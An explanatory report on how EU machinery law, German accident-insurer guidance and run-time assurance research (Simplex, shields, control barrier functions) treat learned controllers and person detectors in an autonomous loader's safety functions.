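In the Regulation, a "supervisor" is a person who watches the machine remotely, not a rule-based component that checks a learned controller. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and sends an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operational.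 The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

A remote supervisor cannot replace the loader's obstacle stop. The control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote command. If the supervisor sends the loader to a parking area and a mechanic steps into its path, the loader must still protect the mechanic.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

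The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps changing its parameters in service. It is disputed whether the term also covers a model that learned only during development and is frozen in service.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the test is whether a system's behaviour emerged from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. It explicitly includes networks that developers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. A frozen network can still respond to patterns that were not in its training data, and nobody programmed those responses. Intertek cites "expert interpretations" without naming any experts or authorities, and it has a commercial interest in a reading that sends more products to outside assessors.

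The recitals give this reading some independent support. A frozen network is still opaque and dependent on its training data, so two of the four concerns in recital 54 apply in full. Recital 55 exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The quoted condition fits the written rule in a laser scanner better than it fits a trained network.

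The main argument on the other side comes from the first half of the same exemption, since a model is "incapable of learning or evolving" once its parameters are fixed. Its developers changed it and then stopped, so it is not self-evolving in the ordinary sense. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing to "machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests changes after the sale. Recital 12 likewise describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions.

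The narrow reading, which counts only models that learn in service, fits the wording better, but the broad reading better fits the reasons for the rule. Under the narrow reading, Part A would contain very few real products, since manufacturers have good reasons not to let a safety function change itself. The rule would also not cover a frozen network that nobody can fully review, although opacity was one of the legislators' stated concerns. A court could reasonably decide either way. The Commission could also settle the matter by using its power to amend the categories in Annex I.

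### What depends on the answer

For a manufacturer, the consequences depend on who supplies the component and what it does.

| Component | If frozen models are self-evolving | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Part A: a notified body is compulsory | Part B: the manufacturer may assess it alone if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Frozen person detector, developed by the loader manufacturer as part of the loader | Part A: a notified body must assess the detector | No special category: the manufacturer may assess it alone |
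| Frozen digging controller with no safety function | No notified body, but the extra control-system requirements may apply | No notified body and no extra requirements |
| Laser scanner with a written distance rule, sold separately | Part B | Part B |

Part B has its own entry for protective devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. Without a harmonised standard (one the Commission has recognised as a way of showing compliance) that covers neural-network detection, the supplier of a separate detector would need a notified body on either reading. The dispute therefore matters most in the second row, where it determines whether a loader manufacturer could assess its own detector or would have to convince an outside assessor.

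The answer also affects which AI requirements apply. The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* gives two conditions for AI in products to count as high-risk: the system must be a safety component or itself a product, and it must be subject to third-party assessment. If frozen models are not self-evolving, a detector built into the loader may not meet the second condition, in which case the high-risk requirements would not apply either.

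A manufacturer may not be able to avoid the high-risk requirements by choosing self-assessment. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft of May 2026 states that a product remains high-risk even if its manufacturer applies harmonised standards and assesses it internally. By that reasoning, a separately sold person detector in Part B could be high-risk even if it is not self-evolving. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and they would not bind a court.

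### How the 2026 amendment moved the AI requirements

Until July 2026, the AI Act listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, so its high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to a learned safety component in a loader. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B on 27 July. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to Section B products, including the test for whether a system is high-risk but not the detailed requirements.

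The Commission must now write those requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and robustness, as well as its provisions on quality management and incident reporting. It must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

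The delegated act has to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must adopt it earlier because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this period by another two. Until the machinery sector has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may use those developed under the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with them, authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of Annex III. But the legislators cited the late preparation of AI standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so manufacturers may have few standards to use at first.

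*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that legislators received the machinery amendment at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time. Parliament approved the whole package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

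### Double assessment or a gap in protection

Industry had asked for the move because it feared duplicate assessments. A loader manufacturer could have faced one assessment of the person detector under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. More than 50 EU and national associations had signed a joint letter calling for simplification. In their view, machine builders already have a safety framework that covers the whole product, and a second procedure would slow the use of AI without making machines safer.

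The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) illustrated its objections in Social Europe in August 2026 with a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages and the driver has to stop the truck. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act contained binding rules for such systems, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent yet. Standards cannot create a legal requirement, only explain how to meet one. The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category, and it wants the Commission to act well before 2028.

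Both sides overstate their case somewhat. DIGITALEUROPE's figure is an upper limit that it derived from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The delegated act will again require much of the underlying work, such as checking training data, and the AI Act already allowed companies to combine some of their assessments. As for the unions' case, the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery to Section B creates a gap of its own only if the delegated act is late or weaker than the AI Act.

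The meaning of "self-evolving" also matters in the forklift example, because Annex III already requires records of safety-related decisions, but only for self-evolving systems. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen detector needs none. Even where the requirement applies, the records are for the authorities, not for the driver or a safety representative. The definition in the final text of the amendment still includes components whose failure endangers people, which should cover AI-supported braking.

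EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French occupational-risk body, concludes that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated act contains. The ETUC reports that the Commission has launched a proposal, but no draft text appeared to be public in early October 2026.

### Whether any of these laws prescribes rule-based logic

The Machinery Regulation does not require any safety function to be rule-based. It prescribes outcomes, such as a machine that stays within its movement space, and recital 48 of the European Union's adopted text allows alternative technical solutions if the manufacturer demonstrates compliance in the technical file. The two machine-learning entries in Annex I imply that learned components may carry out safety functions, since forbidden products would not need assessment. The future delegated act also implies this, because requirements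 on training data would serve no purpose if only written logic were allowed.

Some outcomes are nevertheless easier to demonstrate with written rules. An engineer can point to the program and its protection against alteration to show that a fixed speed limit will not change during operation. For a learned speed limit, the manufacturer would have to show that no combination of inputs could produce a dangerous value. The Regulation places the same burden of proof on the manufacturer in both cases.

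Lorries on public roads come under vehicle law, which in Europe draws on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, and an early amendment extended it from cars to heavy vehicles. It requires the system to avoid causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it sets numerical limits, for example on following distance. These limits apply to the lorry's behaviour, so either a learned controller or a rule-based one may satisfy them. The UN has also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence.

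Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for mobile autonomous mining mainly covers how a mine operates its machines. Under the code, the operator identifies and controls hazards across the whole site, for instance by restricting who may enter the area where driverless trucks work. The code gives guidance on meeting the general duties in safety law and does not require any protective function to be rule-based.

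## The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions

The law lets manufacturers use a learned component in a safety function, but DGUV Test, the German accident insurers' testing body, advises using conventional technology instead wherever it can do the task. That advice is the first of ten principles DGUV Test published in April 2021.

DGUV Test prefers to keep learned components out of safety functions because today's assessment methods limit what assessors can prove about them. A deep network is so complex that the assessor has to treat it as a black box, which makes the assessment much harder. DGUV Test accepts that it must adapt this preference, and if necessary abandon it, as technology advances.

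AI that assists an operator does not count as a safety function, because assistance systems usually do not meet standards such as ISO 13849. Designers must prevent continuous learning from endangering safety functions and give those functions priority over process control, including any AI in it.

DGUV Test also requires a safe "decision-maker", meaning the person or system that chooses between possible actions. If the learned controller commands the loader to keep driving while a laser scanner reports an obstacle, the decision-maker applies the brakes. It should be technical rather than human, and its designers must follow a functional-safety standard. It has to keep the risk acceptable, for example by switching to restricted operation or shutting the machine down. DGUV Test allows the decision-maker to use AI under conditions on data quality, data storage, hardware and software, but states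 that AI-based systems cannot yet replace classical protective devices.

### What has changed since 2021

DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance that also covers quarries, still tells manufacturers to give priority to "classic solutions" where these are available. It also requires that AI decisions be reproducible, that the system check them for plausibility, and that systems with AI have a safety certificate. All motion-planning functions must reach at least PL d or SIL 2, or an equivalent under the car standards. Read literally, this requirement goes further than the 2021 principles and covers a learned controller that plans the loader's path, even if a separate obstacle stop protects people.

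Other papers are more open to learned components. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the insurers' magazine, considers a rigorous safety proof for AI impossible with classical methods, but expects one to become more likely as research and standards progress. KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025), a joint position of German employers, employees, governments and accident insurers, treats AI that performs safety functions as something standards should regulate. KAN wants the AI's decisions to be reasonably explainable, and engineers to decide case by case how far established functional-safety methods can be adapted to AI.

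KAN's main condition, however, is that manufacturers must show that a wrong decision by an AI component cannot make the whole system behave unsafely. If a camera network is the loader's only means of detecting people and it fails to detect a surveyor, nothing else in the machine can correct the mistake. To meet KAN's condition, the manufacturer would need a second means of protection that works when the network fails. A learned component could then contribute to a safety function but could hardly perform it alone.

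### Reviewing a short rule

One argument for rule-based logic is that an engineer can review a short rule completely. The loader's obstacle stop, for instance, can brake whenever an object is closer than

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration. At 20 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², d is 7.9 metres. A reviewer can question every term. If wet ground reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², the loader needs 10.5 metres, and the reviewer has found a dangerous assumption without starting the machine.

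A rule that triggers braking below a set distance is also quick to test. At a given speed, every distance below the limit leads to braking and every distance above it does not, so testers need to check only a few values around the limit. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that this method does not work for learned components. Nobody knows in advance where a network's output will change, and testers cannot try every input, since the number of possible grey-scale images of 640 by 480 pixels has about 740,000 digits.

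The argument also applies to frozen models, because freezing a network does not make it easier to interpret. The argument is much weaker for small models. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, note that simple models of low-dimensional sensor data do not pose the verification problems that image networks do. A fairly complete analysis might be possible for a small network that limits the loader's speed based on three or four tilt and load readings.

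Complex conventional software is also hard to review. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that engineers could in theory assure even the Linux kernel by examining its code, because people designed it to work in a particular way. In practice, no reviewer can check millions of lines as thoroughly as a single formula. Ease of review is therefore a reason to prefer short programs to long ones, as well as written logic to learned logic.

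### Listing and diagnosing failures

Engineers can list the ways a laser scanner and its rule may fail, such as a dirty window, a broken cable, or a reading that stays the same while the machine moves. For each failure, they can add a check that stops the loader. The decision-maker can then act on the fault before anyone is in danger.

A network that fails to detect a kneeling surveyor gives no sign of the failure, because "nobody there" is also a normal output. The network also outputs a confidence score, but Mohseni and colleagues warn that this score does not fully represent the uncertainty in complex models and cannot guarantee that a monitor will recognise a failure.

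If the loader has saved the image, engineers can reproduce a frozen model's error by running the image through the model again. They may discover by experiment that the surveyor's grey jacket caused the error. But they cannot find a faulty instruction to correct, and after retraining they have to validate the whole model again.

Conventional software can also fail in ways that nobody listed, but a programmer can usually find the faulty instruction, see which functions use it, and limit the new tests accordingly. This argument therefore distinguishes learned from conventional components more clearly than the argument about review does, at least for large networks.

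### Tolerating a single fault

DGUV Test also cites two-channel designs, which tolerate a single fault. But two identical copies of a conventional program have the same errors, as do two copies of a frozen network. With either technology, a second channel helps against these errors only if it differs from the first.

Morikawa and Matsubara propose a redundant design with at least three learned components. The components would receive different kinds of input, or different teams would build them with different models and training data. Even then, the researchers think each component may need measures against systematic failures at the integrity level of the original function. A loader manufacturer would probably find it simpler to pair one camera network with a laser scanner.

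The manufacturer must then decide what happens when the channels disagree. If either channel can stop the loader, the scanner still protects a surveyor whom the network misses, but the loader also stops for every boulder. If both channels must agree before the loader stops, it no longer stops for the boulder, but an error by the network can disable the scanner's protection. A learned channel can add protection fairly safely, but using it to avoid unnecessary stops, which is often the commercial reason for installing it, makes people's safety depend on the network again.

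### Tracing responsibility

When a written rule fails, investigators can compare the specification, the code and the records of changes. They may find that an engineer entered the wrong deceleration value or that a mechanic changed a setting. When a neural network fails, the cause may be the choice of images, their labels, the training method or a site that no longer resembles the training data. Several companies may have contributed to these causes.

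DGUV Test requires manufacturers to timestamp and store the data behind safety-related decisions, and to specify the relevant parameters before the AI system goes into operation. With these records, investigators can establish what inputs a frozen model received and what it output. A model that keeps learning is much harder to investigate, because the version involved in the accident may no longer exist. The difficulty of tracing responsibility is therefore a strong argument against continuous learning but a weaker one against frozen models. Large conventional systems with parts from many suppliers have the same problem, because a readable program does not by itself show who should have noticed an error.

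DGUV Test expressly leaves liability out of its principles. Tracing a technical cause can help a court, but it does not determine who is liable. A manufacturer remains responsible for the machine's conformity even if nobody can explain the network's decision.

### What learning can add to a simple function

Machine learning adds little to a function that enforces a speed limit. A network could at best reproduce the comparison of a speed with a number, and the manufacturer would find it much harder to prove that the function works correctly. The same is true of an emergency stop that opens a circuit. Freezing the network does not solve either problem, and a large conventional program would be just as unnecessary for functions this simple.

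This argument is the strongest for the functions it covers because it does not depend on how well engineers can verify networks. Better verification would reduce the drawbacks of using a network for the speed limit, but it would not give anyone a reason to use one. The argument does not extend to recognising people, which DGUV Test itself counts among the tasks that nobody can fully specify. Beckers sees an advantage for AI in difficult outdoor conditions, where it can help keep a machine safe with few interruptions.

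### Strict and moderate versions

The strict version of the position allows no learned components anywhere between the sensor and the brake, while the moderate version excludes them only where a conventional solution exists. DGUV Test's first principle is moderate, although the organization came close to the strict version in 2021, when it refused to accept AI as a substitute for classical protective devices.

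The strict version works well where people can be kept away from the machines. Under DGUV's 2026 guidance, guards or walls must close off such an area, and opening a door must act on the vehicles' controls so that anyone who enters is safe, so no sensor has to recognise a person in an image. In a quarry where authorised staff come and go, the operator can require everyone to wear a transponder, which a receiver and a written rule can detect, but this does not help a visitor who has forgotten to put one on.

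Open farmland is much more difficult because, as KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) notes, the public can generally enter the danger zones there. KAN demands sufficiently reliable detection of workers and third parties, including children, and wants test dummies that represent people standing, kneeling and lying down in everyday clothing. KAN's earlier *Highly automated agricultural vehicles* rejected bumpers that stop a machine on contact as the only protection, especially at higher speeds.

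Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French occupational-safety institute, writes in KAN Brief's *Highly-automated mobile machinery* (2025) that safety scanners cannot cover every situation a moving machine may meet. He leaves open whether autonomous machines can comply with the Machinery Regulation before a better technical solution exists. Supporters of the strict version would have to accept that some driverless machines should stay off open land for now, or drive very slowly. This position is consistent, but it gives up some of the benefits KAN expects from these machines, such as less exposure to dust and pesticides.

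The moderate version avoids this conclusion but leaves open what counts as a usable conventional solution. If a laser scanner protects a standing surveyor but also stops the loader for weeds 40 times a shift, the manufacturer may argue that no such solution exists. DGUV Test gives no limit for unnecessary stops and no measure for comparing the two technologies, so two manufacturers could follow the same principle and choose differently.

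### Selling person detection as "assistance"

German test bodies have found a way to use learned person detection without accepting it as a safety function. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) divides assistance systems into five classes.

| Class | What the system does | Example | Part of the required risk reduction? |
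|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the operator | Camera picture on a screen | No |
| B | Warns the operator | Alarm when someone is behind the machine | No |
| C | Intervenes directly | Braking to a standstill for a person | No |
| D | Intervenes directly and may take over part of the task | The same braking, if the manufacturer relies on it | Yes |
| E | Operates the machine fully automatically | Driverless driving and loading | Outside these test principles |

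In classes A to C, the operator keeps full responsibility and the system does not need a PL or SIL, but it still has to detect and report its own hidden failures. In class D, the system must meet all the functional-safety requirements. Identical equipment can fall into different classes depending on how much the manufacturer relies on it, as with the usage levels of TR 5469. DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung von sicherheitsrelevanten Assistenzsystemen an Maschinen* (2022) already contained the same classes.

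Beckers recommends assistance systems as a way to benefit from AI now. The network supplements the existing safety functions, so it may prevent some injuries and should leave no one worse off than before, as long as the system creates no new hazards and the operator keeps watching for people.

A person detection system that passes its tests is still far from a proven safety function. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) specifies a stationary machine and no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall takes at least 20 positions in full view and 10 behind partial cover, with and without high-visibility clothing, and the system must detect the person every time. The postures include kneeling but not lying down, and the minimum height excludes small children.

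For the positions in full view, the prescribed combinations of posture and clothing require at least 86 checks. If these were independent random trials, a detector that misses one person in 100 would still pass all 86 about 42% of the time. BG BAU, the construction industry's accident insurer, nevertheless requires a pass for its work safety awards.

Critics of the compromise object that operators come to rely on assistance systems for protection. After a loader has braked correctly for people for several months, its driver may check the mirrors less carefully. The system then serves as a safety function without being as reliable as one. DGUV Test anticipated this in 2021 when it required that AI not suggest a level of safety that does not exist. Beckers adds that public enthusiasm about AI can raise operators' expectations. DGUV Forum (2026) considers a purely technical view of AI at work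 too narrow and calls for attention to how people use it.

How much this matters depends on how far the driver's attention drops. Suppose a driver overlooks one person in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 50. If their errors are independent, both miss one person in 50,000. If the driver relies on the detector and now overlooks one person in 20, both miss one in 1,000, which is no better than an attentive driver alone. The driver's error rate would have to rise fiftyfold to cancel the benefit, so a slight loss of attention would still leave people safer. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since dust or low sun can hide a person from both the driver and the camera. The 2026 test principles require a design that prevents risky behaviour, but they do not prescribe a trial of how drivers behave after months of use.

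The compromise does not work for driverless machines because they have no driver to take responsibility. KAN's 2025 paper on farm machinery therefore states that the safety level of current assistance systems is not sufficient for the required detection of people. A driverless machine still needs a complete obstacle stop, even if its learned detector is called "assistance".

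## The case for a learned controller supervised by rule-based limits

A neural network can steer a loader, dig and choose its speed under a rule-based supervisor that can overrule it, for example to stop for people. Engineers who favour this design have to prove that the supervisor and its fallback are safe, but they can treat the network as a black box. The "decision-maker" that DGUV Test requires is a supervisor of this kind.

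### From Simplex to run-time assurance

The idea is older than deep learning. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them, and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

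*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor only has to drive well enough to get the car out of trouble, not fast or elegantly. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

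More recent work applies Simplex to foundation models, large networks trained on broad data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such models should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour, and that the safe controller need not match their abilities. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) proposes a related check for excavators that get their plans from a language model.

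Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, because the checks take place while the machine operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

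The unsafe controller in this case was a human pilot, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but the supervisor works the same way whether the commands come from a pilot or a neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), which notes these limits of the example, identifies ASTM F3269-21, an American standard for aircraft systems, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. According to the paper, run-time assurance is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

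This design is attractive in practice because the safety proof does not become harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it after every change to that controller. A loader manufacturer could retrain the digging network every month without reopening the assessment of the obstacle stop. However, Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the main controller. The more often a network steers the machine toward people, the more often their safety depends on the supervisor.

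### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the supervisor a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A shield in front of the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. If the shield is placed after the learner, it replaces only the unsafe actions the learner chooses. The shield can work during training as well as in service, so the learner does not need to have accidents to learn.

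Engineers need a model of the environment to build a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. The paper demonstrates the tool in small grid worlds where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. A program can list every state of such a world, but not every state of a quarry with surveyors, dust and changing ground.

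Some shields use learned components. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces hand-designed constraints with a "safety critic", a function with trainable parameters that predicts whether the system will remain safe. A manufacturer using this shield would have to justify a second learned component instead of a short rule, which removes the main advantage of supervision.

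### The three patterns in TR 5469

The technical report that defines the usage levels and technology classes also describes architectures for containing a learned component. Egawa and Mariani summarise three patterns from the draft of November 2022:

| Pattern | Principle | Possible use on the loader |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A detection method switches from the learned component to a simpler function without AI | Brake to standstill when the learned controller strays too far from its planned path |
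| Supervision | Constraints confine the learned component to a safe subset of actions | Cap the speed at a value that the free distance allows |
| Redundancy | Several learned components vote, or the system combines their outputs | Let three differently trained networks vote on a digging path |

Redundancy is for cases where engineers know neither suitable limits nor a safe backup. The redundant components should differ as much as possible, including in their labelling rules and computers, as in Morikawa and Matsubara's design. Redundancy is the weakest of the three patterns for anyone who wants a rule-based guarantee, because all the components that vote are still learned.

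A diagram that Myklebust and colleagues adapted from TR 5469 combines voting, limits and a switch to a backup in one chain. The backup is a human or a system without AI, but the supervisory component may be a human, an AI system or conventional logic. Myklebust and colleagues prefer a human supervisor, assisted by a separate monitoring component, because they expect people to trust that arrangement more. A human supervisor may suit a slow decision, such as whether to retrain a model. But a loader at 20 km/h covers 11 metres in two seconds, so a person who takes that long to react cannot replace the obstacle stop.

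### What happens to a single command

Lorentz and colleagues made their skid-steer loader drive itself by intercepting the joystick signals and sending it commands from a laptop instead. A supervisor could sit at the same point, between the learned controller and the machine. It would repeat the following steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller issues a command, such as "accelerate".
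2. The supervisor reads the machine's speed, tilt and distance to the nearest object.
3. It calculates whether the machine could still reach a safe state after carrying out the command for one more cycle.
4. If so, it passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, it either limits the command to the nearest safe value or switches to the backup controller.

The third step must check whether the machine can be kept safe from now on, as well as whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the machine out of danger from then on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that the machine is guaranteed to stay safe if it starts inside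 this set and the supervisor rejects every command that fails the check.

Engineers can define the safe set in advance with a formula, or the supervisor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check where it ends. A formula needs little computing time but is hard to find for complicated machines. Simulation handles a changing environment better, but its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

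Designers must also decide when to return control to the network. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in traditional Simplex, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A loader with this design would need a restart every time a hare crossed its path. The paper's version returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network while the system is in use. A manufacturer could let the network resume control without retraining it during use, and so keep it as a frozen model.

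The backup controller does not have to be rule-based if the check is good enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks avoided collisions within groups of F-16s despite occasionally giving unsafe commands. The check and the aircraft model it relies on must still be trustworthy.

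### Deriving the stopping rule

The formula for the obstacle stop shows how short such a check can be, and it takes only two steps to derive. During the delay t, the loader keeps its speed v and covers v·t. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, so it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during braking is v/2, which gives a braking distance of v/2 · v/a, or v²/(2a). The loader stops in time for a stationary object at distance d if

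d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², this gives the 7.9 metres already mentioned, of which braking takes 5.1. On a wet surface where the brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the total rises to about 13.1 metres. If the supervisor still triggers the brakes at 7.9 metres, the loader hits the object at about 14 km/h. The code is correct and would pass every test on dry ground, but the rule fails because its braking parameter is wrong for the wet surface.

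It also assumes that the object stays where it is. A surveyor who walks towards the loader at 1.5 m/s uses up some of the distance while the loader is stopping:

| Surface | Deceleration | Distance for a stationary object | Distance for a person walking towards the loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3 m/s² | 7.9 m | 11.4 m |
| Wet | 1.5 m/s² | 13.1 m | 19.4 m |

ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, has separate clauses on the approach speed of the human body, the approach speed of mobile machinery and the overall response time of the system. The 2024 edition also covers dynamic separation distances.

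Solving the rule for v turns the stop into a speed limit:

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The loader may drive at 15 km/h on wet ground when it has 7.9 metres free. The supervisor can then slow the learned controller early and reserve full braking for objects that appear suddenly.

### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions generalise this kind of limit. An engineer writes a function h of the machine's state that is positive while there is room to spare and zero at the edge of the safe set. For the loader, h can be the free distance minus the stopping distance. The supervisor then allows only commands that satisfy

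dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.5 per second and the loader has 10 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, it may shrink by 1 metre per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The machine can approach the limit more and more slowly but cannot cross it.

For the loader at 20 km/h on dry ground, the condition limits acceleration to (γ·h − v)/(t + v/a). With 20 metres to spare, the learned controller may accelerate at up to 1.9 m/s². With 10 metres, the loader has to brake at 0.2 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare it has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. Its brakes can do this, since they achieve 3 m/s² on dry ground. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if the machine can always carry out some command that satisfies the condition.

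*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the usual way to apply the condition, in which the filter changes the proposed command as little as necessary. The same method works for other hazards. For tip-over protection, h could be the difference between a stability limit and the loader's current posture. A mechanic can understand a speed limit more easily than an inequality with a derivative, but the method is still rule-based because people write the function and can review it.

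### Experiments on machines and vehicles

A test at Tampere University in Finland most closely resembles the loader. Shahna and Mattila used the ideas in TR 5469 to control a 6,000 kg skid-steer machine (*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, 2025). They trained one network for each side of the machine on a million pairs of wheel speeds and motor speeds. A monitor compared the actual wheel speed with the desired one. If the error exceeded a limit, the monitor switched permanently to a backup controller that adjusts its commands using written equations. If the error exceeded a second, wider limit, the machine shut down.

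On a circular path with a radius of 6 metres, the networks kept the error within a limit that tightened to 0.02 m/s. The researchers gave the backup controller a limit about twice as wide because it was less accurate. They then ran the combined system on an S-shaped path and disturbed it by raising the motor commands by 15%. The error crossed the networks' limit, the backup took over, and the machine followed the rest of the path less accurately.

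The test shows that the switch can work on a heavy machine, but under mild conditions. The left wheels turned at about 0.15 m/s, roughly half a kilometre per hour. The networks calculated the motor speed from the desired wheel speed alone, so they could not correct for the disturbance. The paper puts the disturbance at 82 seconds and the switch at about 80, so the system's reaction time is also unclear. Above all, the monitor checked wheel speeds, so a surveyor in the machine's path would not have triggered it. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), a thesis that summarises the work, lists the paper as unpublished.

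*Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers large electric arms that work close to tunnel walls and other structures. A barrier-function filter limited joint speeds, and both robust versions of it kept the arm inside its workspace and its actuators within their stroke. When the researchers added a controller that adapts the arm's stiffness and damping to the risk of contact, their measure of the filter's interventions fell by 10.3%. The arm's controller was not learned, but the result is also a reason to train learned controllers with the supervisor's limits in mind, because a controller that avoids hazards on its own needs less correction.

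The most demanding tests had human beings in the role of the untrustworthy controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a filter in a modified F-16 for five flights in September 2024. Their filter blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from the limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position. All 14 test points succeeded, and in the altitude test the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The g-force overshot its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. A loader's supervisor needs a margin for the same reason.

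*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a similar test with a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor while the filter tried to keep the car inside it. Near the boundary, the filter often reversed the driver's steering command instead of weakening it. Limiting a command can therefore feel much like losing control, even when the filter makes the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. Every session took place on dry pavement, so the test does not show how the filter would perform on a wet surface.

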